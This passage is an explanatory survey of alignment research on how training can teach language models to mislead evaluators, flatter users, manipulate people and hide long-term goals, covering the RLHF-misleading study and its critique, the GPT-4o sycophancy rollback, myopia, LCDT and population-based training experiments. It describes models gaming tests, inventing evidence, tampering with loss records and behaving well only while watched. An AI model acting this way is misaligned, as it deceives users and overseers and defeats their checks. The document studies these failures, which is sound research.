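A model also usually knows nothing about the hired rater who will judge it, as Williams and colleagues point out, so it can learn only weaknesses that many raters share. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for such weaknesses using real people.

The researchers trained models on two tasks. In the first, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. One reward model for this task was trained on human judgements of such arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. The second task was programming. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

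The evaluators were 35 freelancers, who had three minutes for each story question, and 10 students, who had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements. The table compares their judgements of the models before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
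| Story questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. On the story questions, they learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. These programs often passed all the tests, whereas wrong programs written before RLHF typically failed the first one.

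The programs show that a model needs to know little about its evaluators to exploit them. Training rewarded passing the simple tests that people write. The model acquired and exploited implicit knowledge of how people check code, but this could have come from reinforcement alone. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models. The probe looked for bad outputs rather than a model of the evaluator, so the result leaves open whether their models meet the readable grade.

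The story results are in more doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could judge only how convincing an argument sounded, much like the human simulator in the vault example. After training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

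Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but no longer gave both models the full story, accuracy stayed near chance, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer language model or the reasoning step must therefore account for part of the difference.

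Their critique has gaps too. They reran one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether the answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short, but *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, concedes this probably does not explain most of the programming result.

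That version includes a reply from the original team, who say that popular training software often truncates text, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long document. The first point is weak, because a developer who noticed the truncation would fix it. The second is stronger, because more real training will resemble the flawed experiment as AI systems take on work that their raters cannot check. Together, the two sides suggest that training teaches a system to give true answers when the system can work them out and the reward can distinguish them from false ones, and is more likely to teach it to persuade when either condition fails.

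### A flattering update

The best-known case outside the laboratory came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and began to withdraw the update the following Monday.

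The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, which Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Approval also misled OpenAI when it decided to launch the update. Training had already selected for approval, and the user trial acted as an outer loop that selected for it again. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response.

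As evidence about rediscovery, this episode shows at most an implicit model of people as liking agreement. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that isolates the thumbs signal. It reported no sign that the model singled out vulnerable users, though it had seen users' stored memories worsen sycophancy in some cases.

Even the flattery may not have come entirely from ratings. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for a warmer tone raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief. Some of GPT-4o's testers had worried about this kind of change in tone.

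### How strongly ratings favour flattery

If people clearly preferred flattery, no subtle explanation would be necessary, but the evidence is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how agreeable the preferred replies were in three public collections of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, with the rest tied. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries.

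Much of this preference was reasonable because the user was right. But when the user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preference for agreement depends heavily on who the raters are and what instructions they receive.

A weak preference can still have a large effect under strong optimization. In HH-RLHF, when two replies differ in agreeableness, the odds that people prefer the more agreeable one are 35.5 to 24.9, or 1.43 to 1. A reward model that learned only this preference would give the more agreeable reply a reward higher by ln 1.43 ≈ 0.36. Developers usually penalize the chat model for moving away from its original behaviour. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor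 proportional to e^(*r*/λ), where *r* is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the model originally chose the agreeable reply half the time, it would choose it 59% of the time at λ = 1 and 97% at λ = 0.1. Real replies differ in other ways too, so this example exaggerates the effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier work lacked a complete account of how human comparisons shape the reward and how the reward then shapes behaviour, and sets out to provide one.

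Ratings from ordinary use show the same pattern as the Chatbot Arena votes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users gave thumbs-up at a higher rate to conversations that risked undermining their judgement than to conversations in general. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), flattery increased people's trust in a model and made them less willing to repair a quarrel.

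Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that trained models adjust how much they agree depending on the user. Across 14 models, putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Information about the user therefore affects the models' choices, though this does not show that training on ratings was the cause. A conversation with a different persona also increased agreement, so part of the effect does not come from tailoring the reply to the user.

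### Taking the weakness out of the signal

Two of these studies include a comparison that comes closer to testing exclusion. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgement. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Zhang and colleagues trained some models without any validation-seekers. These endorsed at-fault people 34% to 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the original model. In both cases, the model did not learn to exploit a weakness when doing so was no longer rewarded, as the simple argument against rediscovery predicts.

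Both comparisons used small models and brief training, so they provide little evidence about what a more capable optimizer would find. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the second comparison with a Llama model, the model from one run without validation-seekers still became 6 points more likely to endorse at-fault people who asked for honesty.

Replacing the rater is also not enough to remove the weakness. Zhang and colleagues tried a reward from a separate language model that scored the whole conversation without seeing the user's goal and whose instructions did not mention agreement. When half of the users in training sought validation, endorsement of at-fault people who asked for honesty was still 13 points higher than in models trained without validation-seeking users, compared with 17 points higher under the original reward. The scoring model could see users' reactions during the conversation,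 which probably revealed what they wanted to hear.

An automatic judge in the shop would have the same trouble, because a tired customer who gives in to the timer may still thank the assistant warmly.

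## The argument that short-sighted optimizers do not stay short-sighted

The shopping assistant's designers can score it on its current reply alone, or exclude any gain that comes from tiring the customer. Either way, the score leaves out some of the assistant's effects, and the design works only if the assistant keeps ignoring them. Abram Demski calls this *partial agency*: pursuing a goal through some channels of influence while leaving alone others that would also serve it. An agent with *full agency* uses every channel it has. In *Partial Agency* (2019), a post he labels as very rough intuitions, Demski explains why he had long expected partial agents to become full ones and why he had begun to doubt it.

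### Beliefs that follow the world

If you believe a shop is open and find the door locked, you change your mind. You don't open the shop yourself, although that would also make your belief true. A measure of accuracy only compares beliefs with the world, so in principle either change improves it. Demski uses *directionality* for optimizing in only one of these directions, such as by changing beliefs but not the world.

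Interpreting people differs from steering them in the same way. Suppose the assistant predicts that a customer will buy a kettle, and the customer hesitates. The assistant can reduce its prediction error by revising the prediction, or by starting the countdown timer if the customer then gives in. Revising the prediction is inference use, which fits the human model to the person, while starting the timer would be optimization use, because it changes the person to match the model. Demski therefore counts avoiding the manipulation of people as a case of partial agency, along with respecting an off button.

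Evan Hubinger, who led the work on "Risks from Learned Optimization", called the pattern *myopia* because training rewards whatever does best in the current round, even if that reduces later reward. Garrabrant called it a stop-gradient, after the device that keeps a training signal out of part of a network. Demski explains the analogy with game theory. A player's payoff is *f*(*a*, *a*\*), where *a* is the player's action and *a*\* is the action the other players expect. In a Nash equilibrium, each player chooses the best *a* while treating *a*\* as fixed, even though the other players' expectations depend on how that player behaves.

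In the game of chicken, a learner that treats its opponent's expectations as fixed never finds the most profitable strategy. Two drivers speed towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. Nothing happens if both swerve, and each loses 10 if they crash. In the equilibrium where both drivers behave alike, each goes straight 10% of the time and loses 0.1 on average. But if your opponent knows how often you go straight, their best response to anything above 10% is to swerve every time, so you could always go straight and earn 1.

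The path-specific objective U(*a*, Z_ā) has the same form. The action counts, while the customer's tiredness stays where the default would have left it.

### Why partial agents might not last

The instability argument starts from the claim that a partial agent gets less reward than it could. In the timer example, an assistant that never prolongs a session sells less than one that tires customers out before selling to them.

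The next premise is that selection favours whatever obtains that reward. A training process that rewards only some channels does not respond to the use of others, so it is hard to see how it could keep an agent from using them. Competition also favours patient agents. Demski notes that a patient agent can repeatedly exploit one that cares mostly about the present, for example by buying the other's future income cheaply.

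The remaining premise is that a system that can reason can notice the channel it has been ignoring. Shah argued in a comment on Demski's post that such a system can repeat Shah's own reasoning about what partial agents miss, and that it should then move towards full agency if it really is trying to maximize some simple function of the whole history of the world. On this argument, partial agency erodes as capability grows. Demski had assumed something like this for years, and so expected attempts to engineer partial agency to fail.

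How much of the argument applies depends on who gives the reward. Under a path-specific objective, a sale made by tiring the customer earns nothing extra, so there is no unclaimed reward during training. But if the shop's managers keep whichever version of the assistant sells most, they also select for the sales that the training score was meant to exclude. Shah's premise also applies only if the system already wants something beyond the permitted channels.

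Demski also warns that, even if the score is perfect, indifference in the selection process "does not lead to indifference" in the agents it selects. Suppose training begins with a hundred versions of the assistant, and five of them like to prolong sessions. A score that is indifferent to tiredness gives those five the same marks as the rest, so they are as likely as any other to survive. Demski concludes that designers need a process in which using the forbidden channel makes an agent do worse, and that they should not try to build a partial optimizer by taking a full one and carefully balancing its incentives.

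### Who pays for a manipulation

Demski thinks that ordinary learning is often such a process. Suppose a network learns to predict customers' behaviour one session at a time, and showing a customer a slightly wrong prediction on Monday makes that customer's behaviour much easier to predict on Tuesday. Training on Monday's error weakens whatever produced the wrong prediction, while training on Tuesday's success strengthens whatever produced Tuesday's prediction, including every pattern in the network that can recognize an easy case. Most of those patterns had nothing to do with Monday's prediction, and Demski compares them to parasites that benefit from the manipulation without helping to produce it.

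If *k* patterns share a gain *g* equally and one of them loses *c* by manipulating, that pattern comes out ahead only while *g*/*k* exceeds *c*. The table uses invented values of *g* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.05.

| Patterns sharing the gain | Gain for each | Net result for the pattern that manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | +0.55 |
| 5 | 0.12 | +0.07 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

The network as a whole gains 0.55 in every row. With twenty patterns, training still removes the manipulation because the pattern responsible for it has a net loss. With five, the manipulating pattern has a net gain, but the other four gain more, so it loses influence if the patterns compete for it.

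The competition is explicit in Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that averages over every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those that are simple and have predicted well. Demski points out that a hypothesis gains weight for its accuracy, regardless of how much it influenced the prediction. A hypothesis that predicts honestly on Monday and exploits the easy case on Tuesday therefore gains weight relative to the one that does the manipulating. If the manipulator starts with 99 times as much weight and incurs an extra 0.05 in log loss each time, their weights are equal after about 92 manipulations. At some point in this process, the manipulator has too little weight to shift the prediction, and the manipulation stops working.

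Shah had suggested a simpler explanation, that learning algorithms usually treat each example as an independent draw and so cannot represent how one answer influences the next question. Demski liked this at first, then decided that the independence assumption was not the cause, since Solomonoff induction doesn't make it and still fails to learn manipulation.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, is designed to credit earlier actions with later reward. If the assistant receives its reward at the end of a conversation, training reinforces an opening message that wore the customer down, even if the sale came twenty messages later. Demski's argument then applies only to effects beyond the conversation, or beyond whatever period the designers use. Discounting sets a similar but gradual limit. With a discount of 10% a day, a sale thirty days away counts for about 4% of its value.

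Whether selection favours far-sighted models also depends on how designers compare systems. One commenter proposed that evolutionary algorithms, which copy and vary the best performers in a population, would favour far-sighted models, because a model that made future examples easier would score better later. The commenter withdrew the argument once Demski showed that all the other models would get the easier examples as well. But if the shop gives each version of the assistant its own customers for a month and keeps the one that sells the most, no other version shares the gain, so *k* is 1 and selection favours manipulation whenever *g* exceeds *c*. A commenter on a later post about myopia expects the same of population-based training, which tunes and copies whole systems according to their results.

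This is far from a proof. "Pattern" loosely means whatever training strengthens, I assumed equal sharing for simplicity, and Demski asked whether anyone could formalize the argument.

### Agents that only look short-sighted

Demski makes an exception for inner optimizers, the planners that training may produce inside a network. A planner that manipulates on Monday can also use the result on Tuesday. Few other patterns can benefit from it, so nearly all the gain goes to the planner that took the loss. The number *k* is again close to 1, and training keeps improving the planner. The Sokoban and chess networks are evidence that training can produce planners of a sort.

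He adds that an inner optimizer might be short-sighted, with an objective quite different from the one its designers intended. It might also have long-term goals and still give short-sighted answers in training.

Hubinger developed the last possibility in the thread. A full agent can behave as if it were myopic when its objective discounts the future or when it is being deceptive, so training in separate episodes doesn't rule out full agency. He also thought full agency might be simpler, since partial agency is mathematically odd, and that a learning process that favours simple solutions might penalize partial agency heavily.

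Demski accepted the point about simplicity but distinguished what learning produces in the long run from what it produces in practice. If manipulation loses more than it gains, manipulators lose out eventually, although we might see some before then because they are simple. This reply is weaker against a deceptive agent, because the cost-sharing argument removes only patterns that are penalized during training, and a system that behaves perfectly until its designers stop checking is not penalized.

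Shah claimed that a reasoning system would work its way to full agency. Demski answered that we can reward partial agency as long as the rules of the game stay intact. He did not claim to have solved the problem that a very intelligent system might change the rules, as humans have done with evolution. Shah agreed about the rules but guessed that any partial agency we could train for would either fail or handicap a powerful system too much. Neither offered evidence on this point, on which the instability argument mostly depends.

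### Predictions that change what they predict

Wei Dai, another commenter, described how a predictor could tamper with its loss record without ever looking beyond the current question. Its inner goal is a low value in the memory that stores its loss. While it is weak, it achieves this best by answering well. Once it is capable enough, it could output a string that exploits a flaw in the software reading its answers, and overwrite the stored value. Demski agreed that myopia may be a weaker condition than directionality.

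Hubinger said he would be very surprised by such a system. He expected trained goals to be simple and easy to express in terms of the network's inputs, much as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a concern for spreading their DNA. Dai replied that, with diverse enough training data, a system with a simple goal would score worse than one that cared about the record, so enough training should favour the second. Another commenter pointed out that a system that wants to give accurate answers could learn that accuracy always coincides with a certain value in memory, and start wanting that value instead. If the labels contain errors, the value predicts the reward better than accuracy does. The human simulator in the vault example benefits from labelling errors in the same way.

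A system can influence outcomes through forecasts that people read just as effectively as through flaws in software. "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", part of Demski's *Partial Agency* sequence (2019), uses an imagined general-purpose prediction machine to raise the question of whether a system trained only to be accurate might begin to shape what it predicts. Suppose the shop's page displays a forecast of how many viewers will buy a kettle, and viewers tend to follow the crowd. A forecast of 50% leads half of them to buy, and a forecast of 95% leads 95% to buy. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the average log loss is 0.69 for the first and 0.20 for the second. A system that searched for the lowest loss would therefore choose 95%, causing nearly every viewer to buy a kettle. Scoring each prediction separately doesn't prevent this, because the forecast lowers the loss on that same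 prediction. Ordinary training is less worrying, since it treats the recorded purchases as fixed and could settle on either forecast.

John Maxwell replied to the parable in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019). He did not expect the machine to make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. His "dualist" machine does not treat itself as part of the world it predicts. A later post in the same series points out that this may not be enough to prevent such prophecies. The machine could learn that there is some AI system whose predictions usually come true, predict what that system would say, and say it. This is the kind of rediscovered model that Yudkowsky expected in his basement example, except that here the excluded subject is the machine itself.

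In "Defining Myopia", another post in the sequence, Demski tried to define short-sightedness precisely. Let *f*ₙ(*i*) be the weight an agent gives its *i*th reward when making its *n*th decision. If the assistant cares only about its current reply, *f*ₙ(*i*) is 1 when *i* = *n* and 0 otherwise. If it values all rewards equally, *f*ₙ(*i*) is always 1. An agent is myopic when the weight it gives a particular reward depends on which decision it is making. For example, it might give a Wednesday sale a weight of 0.2 when deciding on Monday and 0.8 when deciding on Tuesday.

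Demski noted that this definition doesn't exclude self-fulfilling prophecies, because they raise the reward that the current decision is supposed to value. He also tried describing a myopic agent as one that passes up some changes that would improve the outcome of every decision by that decision's own standard. He conjectured that no learning system will eventually learn to make every such change, which is nearly the opposite of the instability argument. But he gave a reason to doubt the conjecture. Decisions that value the same reward differently work against each other, so an agent that can modify itself will often have reason to make them consistent.

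### Deals between copies

In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Hubinger and Mark Xu look at agents that care only about the present but still act as if they cared about the future. In their main example, an agent can press a button that gives it +1 reward now but gives the agent in the next episode −10. A myopic agent should press it. Not pressing it represents deception, because a deceptive system also gives up reward now for more later, and the researchers would like such a system to act on its motives early.

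An agent might refrain anyway if it reasons that its predecessor was almost identical and faced the same choice. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it gets 0. Refraining therefore leaves the agent better off by 9, even if it doesn't care about later episodes. This reasoning, called superrationality, requires the agent to understand how similar copies of itself decide.

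Uncertainty about time has a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button lowers the reward of each agent after step 1,000 by 10, and the agent doesn't know which step it is at. Pressing is then worth 1 − 10*p*, where *p* is the probability that the agent is past step 1,000, so the agent will refrain whenever *p* exceeds 10%. A system that cannot tell whether it is still in training may behave well for the same reason.

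Hubinger and Xu therefore distinguish myopic training, which rewards only the present, from myopic cognition, which describes how the trained system reasons. Myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition. Even an agent with myopic cognition could have many different goals. It could myopically pursue "do not press the button", for example, and any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. They think this is unlikely to matter in practice, because such goals are more complicated than the ones training would naturally find.

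Their suggested remedy is what they call a *dumb decision theory*, under which an agent refuses deals with its copies, never considers which step it is at and never adopts a cleverer way of choosing. Ordinary causal decision theory, in which an agent picks whichever action has the best effects, meets several of these requirements. But an agent that uses it would do better on some problems by changing how it decides, so it would have a reason to modify itself. This is the instability argument again, except that the agent itself does the selecting. One commenter thought that ensuring an AI system kept such a theory would be about as hard as aligning it in the first place. A more recent comment is more optimistic about preventing deals between copies. It argues that common forms of reinforcement learning, which reward individual actions, already train reward-seeking agents to refuse such deals,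 though it expects long-term values to prevail once a system reasons at length.

Hubinger and Xu also consider how the assistant might influence the person who judges it. An agent that myopically maximizes approval has an incentive to immediately change the judge's mind, or even their brain chemistry. Decoupled approval reduces this incentive by asking the judge to rate an action other than the one carried out. But the judge has to learn something about an action to rate it, and any information changes them a little. Suppose an agent plans to write a novel full of propaganda for AI. Reading it may persuade the judge, but the judge cannot tell what it would do to readers without reading it. If the judge rejects whatever is unclear, the agent can only take actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain.

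### Cutting people out of the decision

Adam Shimi and Hubinger proposed a specific decision theory of this restricted kind in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, where the L stands for "lonely". An LCDT agent has a diagram of causes and effects in which every node that represents an agent's decision is labeled. Before choosing, it traces each path from its own decision to another agent's decision, or to one of its own future decisions, and cuts the last link. It then picks the action with the best effects in the remaining diagram. In effect, it assumes that nothing it does can change what anyone decides.

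The cuts apply only when the agent chooses, so it can keep and improve an accurate model of how its actions affect people. LCDT is therefore a direct attempt to separate using that model for inference from using it for optimization. It builds the restriction into how the agent chooses, rather than into the training score as a path-specific objective does.

One of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems models deception. An agent goes through some training steps, which an overseer watches, and then some unwatched deployment steps. At each step it can defect or cooperate, without knowing which step it is at. Defecting gets a reward of 1 in training, after which the run ends, and 4 in deployment. With one step of each kind, an agent that always defects gets 1, while an agent that cooperates three-eighths of the time gets about 1.56 on average, so an ordinary planner would sometimes cooperate. An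 LCDT agent treats its behaviour in training as unable to affect the overseer, so it is indifferent between the two actions there, but it prefers to defect in deployment because defecting gets a higher reward. Since it can't tell the steps apart, it always defects, and the overseer catches it immediately.

LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. Shimi and Hubinger concede that an LCDT agent cannot even ask a person to open a door, because it doesn't believe that asking would change anything. An LCDT shopping assistant would regard every recommendation as equally pointless, because it would believe that none could affect what the customer decides. Shimi and Hubinger instead propose using LCDT agents to imitate HCH, an idealized person who can put questions to many copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same. The agent would output whatever HCH would answer, which requires predicting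 people but not influencing them.

A more serious problem for human models is that the guarantee holds only if the diagram labels people as agents. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that LCDT will deceive a human if it models the human as a mechanism, with no single component that counts as an agent. In the shop's data, for example, a node for "share of late sessions that end in a sale" describes people's choices but looks like a statistic about the shop. An LCDT assistant could start timers to raise that share while believing that it has no influence on anyone. Shimi and Hubinger hope that large language models will learn to label agents by default, because they have to reproduce texts full of agents. They also suggest having the agent copy the human habit of seeing agents everywhere, so that it labels too many things as agents rather than too few.

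LCDT also has trouble with planning. An ordinary agent carries out a long plan by counting on its own later decisions. An LCDT agent ignores its influence on those decisions and relies on a fixed assumption about what it will do. If it assumes it will do nothing, it never starts a plan. If it assumes it will carry on as usual, it can take the first step of a long plan as confidently as an ordinary agent, provided the links between the steps don't run through a person.

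### Can a short-sighted system do far-sighted work?

Yudkowsky objects to the whole approach on other grounds. *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (Hubinger, 2021) made myopia part of a plan for building advanced AI safely. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the important tasks are themselves far-sighted. His example was designing a molecular system that affects the physical world over hours and days. He argued that whatever produces a good design has done far-sighted work, even if each of its components looks only one step ahead. He endorsed a paraphrase by the commenter TekhneMakre, who described a kind of conservation law: if a system's plans succeed in having specific distant effects, the system must have reasoned about distant effects.

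John Wentworth, another researcher in the thread, split the objection into two claims. The first is that the tasks worth doing are probably far-sighted, and the second is that a short-sighted solver can't solve a far-sighted problem. Hubinger accepted the first and rejected the second. He defined a myopic optimizer as one whose objective concerns only its own next action, not the action's consequences. Such a system can use deduction and search to reason about distant consequences, but only to work out which action matches its target, such as the answer HCH would give. Hubinger argued that it therefore has no reason to deceive anybody.

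Suppose the shopping assistant's objective is to recommend what an expert adviser would recommend. To find the adviser's answer, the assistant may have to predict which kettle the customer will still like in five years. The objective doesn't reward it for getting the customer to take the advice, so it has no incentive to apply pressure. But if the adviser works on commission and likes to close sales when customers are tired, an assistant that imitates the adviser faithfully will also try to close sales when customers are tired.

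A commenter called dxu, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, said that a good imitation of a process that would deceive people will deceive them too. An imitation too coarse to pick up the deception would probably also miss the planning ability that made the process worth imitating, because both come from reasoning about consequences. dxu added that no simple filter could keep one and discard the other, since the difference between wanted and unwanted strategies depends on human values. Hubinger replied that the solution is to imitate something that isn't deceptive. Designers can't run that process directly because processes like HCH are far too slow.

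Hubinger also conceded that imitating HCH would probably not produce a capable enough system, so designers would need a stronger objective that is still safe for a myopic optimizer to pursue. At least one of his candidates, market making, does not avoid the problem of human models. The system acts as a trader in a market and depends on a person's approval. Hubinger expected a myopic system in this setup to avoid deception but to exploit the approval signal in unsafe ways.

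Richens and colleagues' theorem that a short-sighted agent does not need a model of its environment does not fit neatly with either side. Hubinger's imitator has a next-step goal, but that goal is hard because the right answer depends on the distant future, so in practice the imitator needs such a model. If the process it imitates is good at advising people, the model will include those people.

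## Experiments with short-sighted learners

If Demski's cost-sharing argument is right, training on one example at a time should not teach a system to accept a worse score on one example to make a later one easier, but a slower process that compares whole systems and copies the best ones might. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests both predictions in small environments.

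Krueger and colleagues' motivating case is a recommender that its developers score on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better, but also by changing its users' interests or driving some users away until the remaining clicks are easy to predict. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change in a system's incoming data that the system's own behaviour causes. Some of these changes are welcome, as when a good collision alarm changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts.

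### Present, hidden, revealed, pursued

An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is *revealed* to a learner that would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, any classifier would score better if it fitted itself to the test set. Developers hide this incentive by keeping the test set out of training, but it is still present.

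The shopping assistant has an incentive to wear customers down over several weeks as long as tired customers buy more. Scoring the assistant only on its current reply is an attempt to hide that incentive from it.

Observing a learner's behavior is rarely enough to tell whether an incentive is hidden from it. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive by chance, or because the learner is too small or trained too briefly. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

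### Two tests of short-sightedness

In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero in the next round. The learner is scored on squared error. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives a total expected error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error on the first, which lowers the total to about 1.25.

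The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move, which it cannot see.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Hubinger and Xu's button problem has the same structure. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to value only its current reward, so it passes the test if it defects. Cooperating represents giving up something now to bring about a better situation later, as a far-sighted manipulator would.

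With ordinary training, learners passed both tests almost every time.

### Adding a slower loop

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a method that trains many learners side by side. After each interval, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The rewards and the short-sighted training within each interval stayed the same.

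Learners now often failed, especially when the population was large (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and the intervals were short. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that cooperates by luck, and shorter intervals give selection more chances to spread that behavior.

The researchers propose two mechanisms. The first is that the outer loop works over a longer period than the training inside it. After a few rounds, a learner that has cooperated earns more than one that has defected, so population-based training copies the cooperator. To isolate this mechanism, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used reinforcement learning to maximize the total reward over each interval. Learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round.

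Population-based training produced cooperation even with intervals of a single round, so there must be another mechanism. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favors learners that are cooperating now because they probably cooperated in the previous round too, and are receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

Their example has five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the procedure replaces a second agent with a copy of it. In the next round, the copy earns 0.5 because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original earns −0.5 because it has now defected twice in a row. If we follow the payoffs one round further, both defectors earn −0.5 while the other three still earn 0. Selection then starts to replace defectors with copies of cooperators, and a few rounds later all five cooperate again.

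Each agent in this test consists of a single adjustable number and, unlike the agent in Hubinger and Xu's problem, does not reason about its predecessors. Selecting agents by their results has the same effect as that reasoning.

### A failure with no outer loop

The correlation can also mislead a single learner. Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. Krueger and colleagues ran it with no outer loop, no weight on future rewards, and random actions a tenth of the time. In three of five runs, it settled into cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, it failed in 10. Persistent failures still occurred when the researchers extended the experiment from 3,000 to 50,000 rounds.

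If the learner's previous move were cooperation as often as defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so it would defect. But a learner that mostly repeats its previous move mostly gets the reward for cooperating after cooperation, which is 0, or for defecting after defection, which is −0.5. Whenever the average for defecting rises above the average for cooperating, the learner starts to defect. It earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 each time, until the average for defecting falls enough that it cooperates again. In the failed runs, both averages stayed close to −0.07.

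This failure occurred only when the researchers gave the learner one invented memory of defecting and losing 0.5, and started it in the state that follows cooperation. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that training on immediate reward alone can produce far-sighted behaviour, but gives no evidence that it usually does.

The same confusion could arise in a shop. Suppose long replies tire customers, and that with the timer a short reply sells to 62% of tired customers and 27% of rested ones, while a long reply lowers both figures by 5 points. Short replies therefore sell better to both groups. But if long replies have caused most of the tiredness, perhaps 80% of the long replies in the assistant's records went to tired customers and 80% of the short ones to rested customers. In those records, 50% of long replies and 34% of short ones are followed by a sale. An assistant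 that cannot see tiredness and learns from these averages will write long replies and keep its customers tired.

An assistant that could observe tiredness would compare long and short replies within each group and choose short ones. Withholding the tiredness estimate therefore has a drawback that the earlier discussion of exclusion left out, because the policy loses information that would let it tell a good reply from one sent to a customer who was already worn down.

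### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*, which runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy after each round. If a learner gives something up to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. This applies Demski's argument about shared gains, since selection compares learners with one another and the one that made the sacrifice now falls behind.

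Context swapping cut the undesired behaviour to near the level of ordinary training in both tests, and it stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation in any run. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with intervals of one round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### A simulated news recommender

The researchers next built a crude model of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users become more loyal to the site the more the top article interests them, so their type visits more often. Their interest in the type of article shown at the top also grows a little each time. The recommender is a small network that learns to predict clicks.

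Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the user population. They ran 20 trials with population-based training, which copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps, and 20 without it. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but the users also changed faster. Their interests moved further from where they had started, and the mix of visitors shifted more. In these simulations, the audience typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

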